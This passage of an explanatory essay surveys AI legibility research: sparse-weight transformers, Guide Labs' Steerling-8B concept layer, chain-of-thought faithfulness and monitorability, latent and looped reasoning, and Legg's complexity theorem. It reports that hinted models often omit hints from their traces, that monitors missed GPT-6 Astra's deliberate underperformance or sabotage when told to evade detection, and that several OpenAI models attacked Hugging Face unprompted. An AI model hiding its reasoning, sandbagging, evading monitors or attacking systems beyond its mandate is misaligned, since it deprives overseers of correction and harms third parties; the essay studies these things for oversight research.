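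They don't propose to build leading models this way. They hope to train sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and use them as a guide to what to look for in dense ones. They also hope to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned translations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. If this worked on large models, a developer could deploy the efficient opaque model and use the sparse one to study it. The tests so far cover two simple tasks in a four-layer network.

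### How much of the cost is due to hardware

Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues note that the circuits that do this on Nvidia's H100 chip perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The fast circuits aren't suited to skipping zeros scattered through a matrix, so the simplest approach is to multiply the zeros too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted.

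Gao and colleagues don't say how much of the hundredfold or thousandfold increase in compute comes from this, but the paper's details allow a rough estimate. A program running a finished model could skip the zeros and use the slower part of the chip. It would do a thousandth of the work at about a sixteenth of the speed, which in theory would make it about 60 times faster. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that this approach was faster when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

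Skipping zeros can save less computation in training. Each step needs three large multiplications of roughly equal size, and only two of them involve the sparse weights. The third, which computes how the weights should change, multiplies two dense matrices. Skipping zeros could therefore make training at most about three times faster, unless someone finds a good way to approximate the third.

The reported compute probably includes the multiplications by zero. If so, hardware could account for much of the compute used to run sparse models but less of the compute used to train them. Specialized chips would help only partly, because they would have to fetch each scattered weight separately, and the wiring for that takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Some of the remaining compute is due to immature methods. For example, many neurons in the sparse models never become active.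 The researchers see considerable room for improvement.

### Reading single weights

A circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

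Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions to pick out those places, and the program tests the best one on new text. Restoring the weight only in the places the function picks out must recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing it everywhere. Restoring it only in the other places may recover no more than 25%. A function that picks out more than half of the text doesn't count, since it would pass too easily.

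The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions reliably passed on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and the sparse one did about six times better. One of its weights mattered mostly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". The comparison supports the claim that sparse weights are more legible, and it doesn't depend on the 20 hand-picked tasks. But 85% of the nonzero weights failed even in the best model, and a passing description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

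### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs used a much looser constraint. In August 2026 it presented Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The design adapts the concept bottleneck, an older idea in which a model first estimates how strongly various named concepts apply to its input, then works out its answer from those estimates. To identify a bird in a photograph, for example, such a model might first estimate whether the bird has webbed feet and a hooked beak.

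Steerling's concept layer comes at the very end, just before the model scores the possible next words. An ordinary transformer passes a list of numbers, h, directly to the scoring step. Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a sum over named concepts, each weighted by the model's confidence that it applies. Similarly, u is a weighted sum over unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and e is the remainder. The scoring step is linear, so each word's score splits exactly into contributions from k, u and e.

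Suppose the word "goalkeeper" gets a score of 5.0. The concept "football rules" might contribute 2.5 of that, "sports injuries" 0.8, unnamed concepts 1.4, and the remainder 0.3. A user can read this list, then turn a concept up or down to see how the text changes.

Changing the text in this way also helps to answer Drew McDermott's complaint about names that a program ignores. Guide Labs boosted randomly chosen concepts while the model was writing, and another language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average rose from 0.03 without boosting to 1.07, compared with 0.91 when the prompt described the concept instead. The names therefore correspond to something that affects the output. But boosting made the writing worse, and it had no effect on about a third of the concepts, however strong it was. After further training that included practice at writing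 with boosted concepts, the average reached 1.25 and the writing improved somewhat.

### Where the concepts came from

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs had programs build one. A language model tagged 44 million passages with short phrases about their topic, purpose and tone, which produced 14 million different tags. Other programs grouped similar tags and discarded incoherent groups. A language model then named the remaining groups and merged duplicates, leaving over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs used a smaller model to label the whole training text with these concepts, and penalized Steerling during training when its own estimates disagreed with the labels.

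The company also checked whether people recognize these concepts. Nine people saw lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts, without the names. They judged the words to form a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses and to be incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine's names received an average rating of 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

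### A fixed offset or a growing penalty

Developers who face competition need to know whether the cost of legibility grows as models get larger. Guide Labs compared four families of models. Two were ordinary designs, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in masked words, which is the design Steerling uses. The other two added the concept layer to these. For each family, the company trained models of various sizes at four levels of computation and fitted the curve

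L = a · C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation, L is the lowest prediction error the family achieves with it, and a and b are constants. A larger b means that the error falls faster as computation grows.

| Design | b without concepts | b with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Fills in masked words | 0.053 | 0.072 |

With ten times the computation, error falls by about 13% in the ordinary next-word models and about 15% in the concept models. The company concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

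The evidence is encouraging but doesn't establish this. Taken literally, the table implies that concept models improve faster and should eventually win, but the company doesn't believe that. It points out that the library is the same size in every model. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The resulting handicap is largest in the smallest concept models and shrinks with scale, which makes their curve look steeper. This effect could hide a real penalty that grows slowly with scale.

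The comparison also covers a fairly narrow range of computation. The levels the paper lists run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations for the ordinary models, a factor of about 17, and span a factor of about 31 for the concept models, though the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, 760 times the largest budget for the ordinary models.

Guide Labs tested whether its small concept models could predict the results of Steerling, its large one. The best fit, which used a slightly more elaborate curve, predicted an error of 2.61, but the actual error was somewhat worse, at 2.72. Only a comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data, could show whether the concept layer was responsible for the difference.

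### Steerling against other models

Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times more computation, averaged 57.8%, so Steerling's average was about 11% lower. It scored above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Most of the models it was compared with date from 2023 and 2024.

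The gap was wider among the versions trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people would use. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

These models differ from Steerling in their training data and in many other ways, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, but they make a very large penalty unlikely. If the layer had wasted 99% of the computation, as the sparse weights did even in the best case, Steerling would be unlikely to have beaten models trained with at least twice as much computation.

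### What Steerling leaves unread

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it offers Steerling through its own product. It also designed the four measures of interpretability, three of which test for things that the training directly rewards.

One of them, "concept contribution", is the share of each prediction that passes through the concept layer rather than the remainder e. It was 88% for the model before instruction training. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts. There are three times as many of these as named concepts, and they are trained to capture whatever the named ones miss, so the figure could be high even if the named concepts contributed very little.

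The company could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder. It tried this on a smaller model and decided against it because the model lost too much ability. The somewhat stricter constraint caused this loss even though it would only have moved more of the prediction into concepts that mostly have no names.

A more basic limitation is that the concept layer is only the last step before the output, and everything below it is an ordinary transformer. A user can learn that "sports injuries" added 0.8 to the score for "goalkeeper", but not why the model applied that concept. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that the entire model is understandable.

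A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" might encode gender too. The user would see the concept's correct contribution, but its description would be incomplete. Guide Labs trained the model in ways meant to discourage this, but the training doesn't rule it out.

The concept layer therefore provides only a fairly modest kind of legibility for its low overhead. Steerling shows which topics influenced a word, while the sparse models show, for a few small tasks, how the computation works from one connection to the next. Nobody has yet achieved the second kind of legibility with similarly low overhead.

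### Whether the library is built-in knowledge

Programs extracted Steerling's concepts from text, whereas Cyc's staff wrote their axioms one by one, so on a strict definition the concepts are not hand-coded. But people decided what kinds of tags to collect, set the thresholds for keeping and merging groups, and fixed the list before training began. The model can't replace a named concept with a more useful one. Sutton advised against building in the contents of minds, and his advice seems to apply to a list of concepts even if a machine compiled it.

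Steerling's design is therefore more legible than an ordinary transformer's and has more knowledge built in. The concept models seem to have lost little performance, so neither difference can have hurt performance much at the scales Guide Labs compared, unless one helped enough to hide the harm from the other.

That could change with scale. If larger models learn to make useful distinctions for which people have no words, a fixed list of human concepts could become a handicap, as the pronunciation dictionary did for stronger speech recognisers. Steerling can avoid this by relying more on its unnamed concepts, but it would then become less legible as it improved. The concept contribution score wouldn't show this loss, since it counts named and unnamed concepts together. A better test would track the share of the named concepts alone as models grow.

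Guide Labs expects future libraries to adapt rather than stay fixed. That would bring the design closer to Sutton's advice, but people would still need to be able to understand the concepts the model added.

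## Reasoning models that write out their steps

The sparse models and Steerling are more legible than ordinary language models because their developers restricted them. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers adopted this method because it improved the answers, and the models became partly legible as a side effect. The written steps, known as a chain of thought or trace, are mostly in ordinary words, and getting them didn't require the huge amount of compute that sparse weights do.

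### Training on final answers

OpenAI's first convincing results with this kind of training came in mid-2023, according to its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. A common version of the training works as follows:

1. *Attempt.* The model writes several solutions to one problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the solutions differ.
2. *Check.* A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
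3. *Compare.* The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. *Adjust.* Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The tokens in the right attempts get a weight of 0.75, and those in the wrong attempts get −0.25. The program doesn't check the steps, and nobody codes them by hand, so the model learns which ways of reasoning work.

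Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives a simple example of the result, in which a model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, works out that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7, although nobody programmed it to check its guess and go back.

### Why writing more helps

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that writing out steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work it can do in one pass. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and continue from there.

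Suppose a problem takes 300 steps that must happen in order, and a network with 100 layers can do at most one step per layer. The network can't solve the problem in a single pass, but it can if it writes down its progress every 100 steps. Later passes can also look up vectors from earlier ones, but those vectors feed only into higher layers, so this doesn't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, concludes that long chains of serial reasoning have to go through the written text. If that is right, models leave a written trace on the tasks that most need careful reasoning.

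A smaller model can also make up for its size by writing more. In one comparison that Raschka describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna performed about as well as the larger GPT-5.6 Sol but used 80% more tokens. The comparison covers only one level of performance, so it doesn't show how much either model could improve by writing more.

Models can do a fair amount without writing out their steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's September 2026 model on tasks it must answer with a single token. The researchers fitted a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths and estimated a time horizon of about 19 minutes. This figure is rough because the fit includes ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, which they assumed Astra would fail completely. They added these because Astra had reached the ceiling on ten of the existing benchmarks.

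### Whether the trace gives the real reasons

A person can read a reasoning model's trace, the steps it writes out, much like a student's working. Researchers call a trace faithful if it is a true account of how the model reached its answer. A readable trace may not be faithful, because the network that chooses each token is as opaque as any other.

The usual test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the hint influences the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports such a test on 12 models. Hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. These are the rates for eight of the models:

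| Model | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

The newer DeepSeek model was more faithful than the older one, and Qwen3.5 was more faithful than QwQ, which comes from the same family. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that more capable models don't have to be less faithful.

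The rates also depend on the scoring method. A language model judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint, and a second scoring method gave an average of 82.6%. With either method, a reader relying only on the trace would miss the hint's influence in a substantial share of cases.

*TRACE* (2026) summarizes some less encouraging earlier experiments. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did not reveal the hints they had used. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or corrupted them, and found that the answers could stay the same. *TRACE* concludes from these results that a trace is often post hoc, meaning the model produces it to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

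That may be true of easy questions, where the model doesn't need the steps. The trace may then be no better a guide than sample games picked to justify an AlphaGo move. But if the depth argument is right, it should be harder for the model to reach the same answer without the trace when the problem takes many steps. So these experiments show only that a reader has to know whether the model needed a particular trace, not that traces are unreliable in general.

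### Traces that drift away from plain language

The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't encourage the model to keep the trace in ordinary English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of whether a trace is still readable. A reader gets part of the trace, without the problem, and must predict the final answer. For example, if the partial trace shows that some tickets cost $36 and ends partway through subtracting that from $50 to find Sam's change, the reader should predict 14.

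The readers were the model that wrote the trace and other models. If a model could complete its own traces but other readers couldn't, it would have developed something like a private notation. But all these readers are language models, which might be able to follow text that people can't.

Developers could reward traces for being readable, but a model might then learn to write traces that look good rather than ones that reflect its reasoning. For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning, and it expects that enough pressure on them would make them less useful to monitors. However, it accidentally graded some traces while training several models. It analyzed these cases and found no clear harm, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

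Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a safer kind of reward. They and their colleagues reward a trace C for its mutual information with the model's output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the trace, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If a response is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is one bit. The trace removes the whole bit if it shows which of the two the response is, and none of it if it contains only empty phrases. This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to tailor its traces to one.

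They tried this reward on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful to monitors, and all three improved. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces. Still, a trace can predict an output without giving the real reason for it, so the reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

A large developer's models write far too many traces for people to read, so other models do most of the reading. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, scores traces by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones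 scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, monitors missed deliberate underperformance or sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial" and saying that it holds at most output lengths.

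OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. Astra also violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Raschka notes that the drop in monitorability mostly coincides with shorter, less informative traces. He thinks more capable models write less because they make fewer mistakes.

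If he is right, monitors will have less to read as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reaches a similar conclusion. It links better reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(i)),

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers want this number to be as low as possible, and they spend most of the computation in early training on reducing it.

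OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over their traces. It calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their steps.

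This seems to be a better argument for a conflict between scale and legibility than anything in Sutton's history. Legibility can decline without anyone choosing an opaque design, because as developers improve the network in the usual way, more of the work fits into a single pass.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers want models to reason without writing out their steps in words. When an ordinary model writes a token, its last layer produces a vector, which the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, looks up that token's own vector, and feeds this into the first layer for the next pass. The only information that returns to the first layer is therefore which token was picked.

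*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes models that skip the choice:

1. The model reads the question x and computes a final vector, h.
2. It feeds h back in as the next input, sometimes after a learned transformation g, without turning it into a word.
3. It repeats this for a fixed number of passes, K.
4. It goes back to choosing words and writes the answer.

The next input is e(t+1) = g(h(t)), where h(t) depends on the question and all the earlier vectors. The user sees a question and an answer, with K lists of numbers in between.

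Coconut and CODI, two systems that reason in vectors, learned from written reasoning. Coconut's training replaces written steps with vectors one stage at a time, while CODI learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. Neither system has hand-coded steps, so comparing hidden with written reasoning tests almost only the effect of legibility. The main reservation about this comparison is that written reasoning benefits from the human explanations in a model's training text.

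Results so far are mixed. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Coconut, built on the small 2019 model GPT-2, almost always beat a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its steps, though both were 98.8% accurate on one logic test. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a trade-off in which written reasoning was more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (42.9%), while Coconut was more accurate on tasks that require exploring many possibilities (97.0%).

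These models are small, and a fair comparison has to account for computation as well as accuracy. A hidden step takes about as much computation as a written token, since each is one pass through the network. A good test would give both methods the same number of passes and repeat the comparison at several sizes, up to models that people use.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer is a milder way to move reasoning out of the text. It runs each token through the same layers more than once before choosing the next token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that uses its 22 layers twice. It does about as much computation as a model with 44 layers but stores only half as many layer weights. The model can still write out its steps, but it can do more computation between one word and the next.

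*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarizes, compares looped models with ordinary transformers, matching them on computation per token, memory and total parameters. It does not compare them with models that write out their reasoning. The paper estimates that looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. This saving is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold difference between dense and sparse models.

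*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that a single extra loop worked best. Looping can be an alternative to written reasoning, but the paper also found that using both improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The paper suggests that writing breaks the problem into steps and looping improves the work within each step.

Looping may even leave intermediate output that people can read. Some looped models learn to work with a varying number of loops, so the state after each loop can already produce a token. In one person's informal test of this on Ouro, a small model from ByteDance, the token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader can see where the extra loops changed the output, but not why.

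### What leading models use

In September 2026 The Information reported that Astra uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed the design. Pachocki said only that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also be true of a model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 and no looping.

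Astra still writes out its reasoning, and no leading developer appears to have replaced written steps with vectors. There is also no good evidence that looping caused Astra's drop in monitorability. Some of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than that rivals might copy the technique and take it much further.

### Whether written reasoning will last

Those who expect hidden reasoning to win argue that words carry too little information. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 4,200 times as much. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, calls written reasoning redundant and constrained by the discrete, sequential nature of language. A model that reasons in writing has to take up one possibility at a time, whereas one that reasons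 in vectors can combine several and narrow them down later.

The calculation exaggerates the advantage. The model may not have 65,536 bits worth passing on, and an ordinary transformer can already look back at its earlier vectors. Words also have the advantage of being exact. A model that has written "36" can read back 36 a thousand tokens later, while small errors in a vector may build up as the model feeds it back. That would fit the better results of written reasoning in arithmetic.

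One argument for written reasoning is that it suits the way language models are trained. They first learn from human text, which includes many examples of people working through problems in words. Reinforcement learning can then raise or lower the probability that the model gives each token. A vector that the model computes rather than samples has no such probability. Turing Post describes this as the obstacle that hidden reasoning had run into, although researchers may find ways around it.

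Developers also have their own reasons to want a trace. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' traces was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, which it says takes significant compute. A company that spends compute this way has a commercial interest in traces that are worth reading. If OpenAI did limit looping for that reason, competition hasn't yet overridden that interest.

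Written reasoning seems likely to survive for some time, since hidden reasoning hasn't so far shown an advantage large enough to justify giving up the trace. It is less clear how much of the reasoning will stay in the text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning, and asks them to publish standard tests of it. draganover asks every leading lab to publish how its models' ability to work without written steps changes as perplexity falls, as OpenAI has already done.

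## Whether capable systems must be too complex to read

The best argument that capable systems will be opaque starts from Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, not from the results of past contests. If a capable system has to contain that much complexity, perhaps nobody could read it, whether people or a machine put the knowledge there. Legible systems would then lose because none could be capable enough to compete.

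### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a precise version of the claim that ability requires complexity. His predictors are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The endless sequence 010101... has very low complexity, because one line of code can print it. If a sequence starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever, its complexity is almost certainly about a million bits, because the program has to contain the results. The complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

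Legg's theorem is that if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. The proof constructs a sequence that p always gets wrong:

1. Ask p for its first guess and write down the opposite bit.
2. Show p the sequence so far, ask for the next guess, and again write down the opposite.
3. Continue forever.

For example, suppose p predicts 0 first and then always predicts a repeat of the previous bit. The procedure produces 101010..., a very simple sequence that p never learns. In general, a program for the sequence needs only a copy of p and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so p's complexity must be at least about n.

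The bound is nearly exact. Legg also describes a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n and has complexity at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1), plus a constant. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 plus the constant. He allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so faster computers can't get around the theorem. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) concludes that no program people could actually run can learn all computable data.

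### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it does not prove that AI systems will inevitably become harder to interpret as they improve, though people cite it as proof in online discussions. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns the sequence with the million coin tosses, since it makes no more mistakes once the tosses are over.

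Legg also shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate reasonably fast, which here means reaching the n-th bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. He calls the sequences that require a complex predictor "practically impossible to compute". Useful tasks probably don't often involve such sequences.

The short predictor would be too slow to use. To guess the 101st bit, it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps. A system that has to answer quickly probably needs to store a great deal of knowledge. That is a sensible argument that capable systems must be complex, but it depends on limited computing time, which Legg's theorem does not consider.

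Wyeth applies the theorem to trained language models, which can learn new patterns from a prompt. If someone could prove that a model learns every sequence up to complexity n, the theorem would give a lower bound on the model's complexity. But Legg proved that, for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to state such claims, there is a limit on n beyond which no such proof exists for any predictor. He puts the limit on the order of 1,000. So nobody can use the theorem to prove that a particular model has a complexity much above 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text. Large models are surely far more complex than that, but showing it requires other evidence.

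Legg concludes that very powerful predictors will be difficult or impossible to analyse mathematically, which matters for anyone who hopes to prove a system's abilities. But such a proof would have to cover every sequence up to a given complexity, and people understand many programs without that kind of guarantee.

### Complex but readable

Even if a capable system has to be complex, it may still be readable. A large encyclopedia is very complex in Kolmogorov's sense, because no short program could generate all its facts. But a reader can use the index to find the entry on tires and understand it in a minute. Chess tablebases have low complexity, because a short program can generate them, but they are largely opaque.

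*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) formalizes the argument that complex systems resist explanation. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below a threshold, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and equally complex. The proof is sound, but the definition counts a tablebase as interpretable, because a short program can generate it, while excluding an encyclopedia. Rao's definition assumes the link between complexity and unreadability that the argument is meant to establish.

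Rao also shows that explaining a model near one input can be much simpler than explaining it across all inputs. This fits the encyclopedia example, since most readers want an answer about one case.

An experiment in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that complexity doesn't determine readability. It compares two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Displaying each neuron's activity as an image shows how the network builds up the picture.

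Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same picture. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and the other learned the finished picture through conventional training. The evolved network came close to having one part for each feature of the picture. The trained network split single features among disconnected parts, and parts that should have been independent affected one another, a structure the researchers compare to spaghetti code. Since both networks compute the same function, they have the same Kolmogorov complexity by definition, but the evolved one is much tidier inside. These are toy networks that each produce only one picture, and nobody has found a comparable pair among large models.

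### Whether the subject matter sets the difficulty

1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that deep learning isn't what makes language models opaque. Any model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent everything people write about, including things that don't exist. 1a3orn therefore expects any such model to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design. Matrices may be among the easier designs to interpret, because anyone with the file can read the numbers exactly and the calculations are synchronized. In a brain, by contrast, cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection can be a huge task.

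The subject matter probably explains much of the difficulty of reading capable systems, but not all of it. The skull networks differed greatly inside even though they had the same task. OpenAI's sparse models also had much smaller circuits than equally capable dense ones. However, the sparse models needed far more computation, so a weaker version of 1a3orn's claim could still be true. Among systems built with the same amount of computation, the most capable ones may all be hard to read.

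In the discussion of 1a3orn's post, one person argued that if people can translate a trained network into a readable program, they could have looked for that program directly. Someone replied that such a program may exist even if nobody could find it that way. For example, a common type of neural network can apparently always be converted into an equivalent decision tree, but searching directly for the tree might take longer than the lifetime of the sun. If so, the practical way to get a legible system might be to train an opaque one and then translate it.

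1a3orn is fairly optimistic that people will eventually be able to read trained networks. The post compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who finds Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions hopelessly confusing. Kepler later used those tables to discover his laws.

### Learners that turn into noise

Wyeth thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Being able to read the original algorithm might then do little for safety. He relies on Legg's theorem and also on an argument from compression. The shortest program for a task has no pattern that could be used to shorten it further, so it looks random to an outsider. If understanding is a form of compression, a system that understands a lot should look random too.

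But a compressed encyclopedia also looks like noise, and a reader with the right software can unpack it. To make a system legible, people need a readable version of it, not necessarily the shortest one. Actual networks are also far from maximally compressed. Researchers removed about two thirds of the weights from the 2012 speech recognition network without making it less accurate. Wyeth's argument does suggest that a readable version might take up more space or run more slowly.

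He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems there is always a faster program. A commenter explains that the faster programs in the proof replace long calculations with stored answers. These programs gain speed by adding content that nobody can explain, but the problem in the proof is highly contrived.

### What a legible alternative would be

Steven Byrnes raised the dilemma of whether to write "tires are usually black" into source code or let a system learn it, as GPT-3 did. He wanted to know what people who complain about inscrutable networks would build instead. He was especially puzzled by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk who calls GPT-3 inscrutable, because he assumed Yudkowsky had some alternative in mind.

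One answer is that a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a known format. The system might have a billion concepts, but people would know how it represents and uses them. This would be an improvement over a network in which researchers first have to find the concepts. Someone would still have to check that each concept means what its label suggests, which was Wentworth's worry.

A known format also doesn't guarantee that people can predict what the system will do. XCON stored its knowledge as readable rules, but a new rule could change when the old ones applied. Encyclopedia articles don't interact like this. So the proposal depends on whether a capable system's knowledge can be divided into parts that people can understand more or less separately.

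Another answer is that only the system's goals need to be legible. Nobody could follow everything a very capable system knows about the world, but people might not mind if they could read what it was using this knowledge for. AlphaZero partly works this way. Its programmers made winning its goal, and the rules define a win, so people know what its moves are for even when they can't explain a particular one.

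This would be harder for a goal such as not harming people. The goal depends on what the system counts as harm and as a person, so someone would have to understand at least those parts of its knowledge. Developers also can't simply read a language model's goals from its training procedure. Wyeth notes that a transformer trained to predict text may not just be optimizing its predictions, and he suspects the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

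### Legibility as built-in knowledge

Even if developers let a machine discover everything for itself, someone could object that requiring the result to be readable is another way of building in human choices. Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", and a legibility requirement rules out many approximations before the search begins. On this view, the bitter lesson applies to the requirement too, and it will hold systems back more and more as computation grows.

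This argument from Sutton's lesson to the conclusion that legible systems lose works for some constraints, but it treats every human requirement as human knowledge. Suppose a company requires a model to fit on a phone. That limit may well make the model worse, but it contains no claim about language or chess, and Sutton's examples don't show how much such limits matter. A pronunciation dictionary, by contrast, contains claims about how people speak, some of which were wrong for Indian and British speakers.

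Legibility constraints can be either kind. A rule that most weights must be zero is like the phone limit, since it doesn't specify which connections matter. Steerling's list of named concepts is more like the dictionary, because it reflects a judgment about which distinctions are useful. Written reasoning is somewhere in between, because it requires a model to express its steps in human words, but those words can describe almost anything.

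### Convolution

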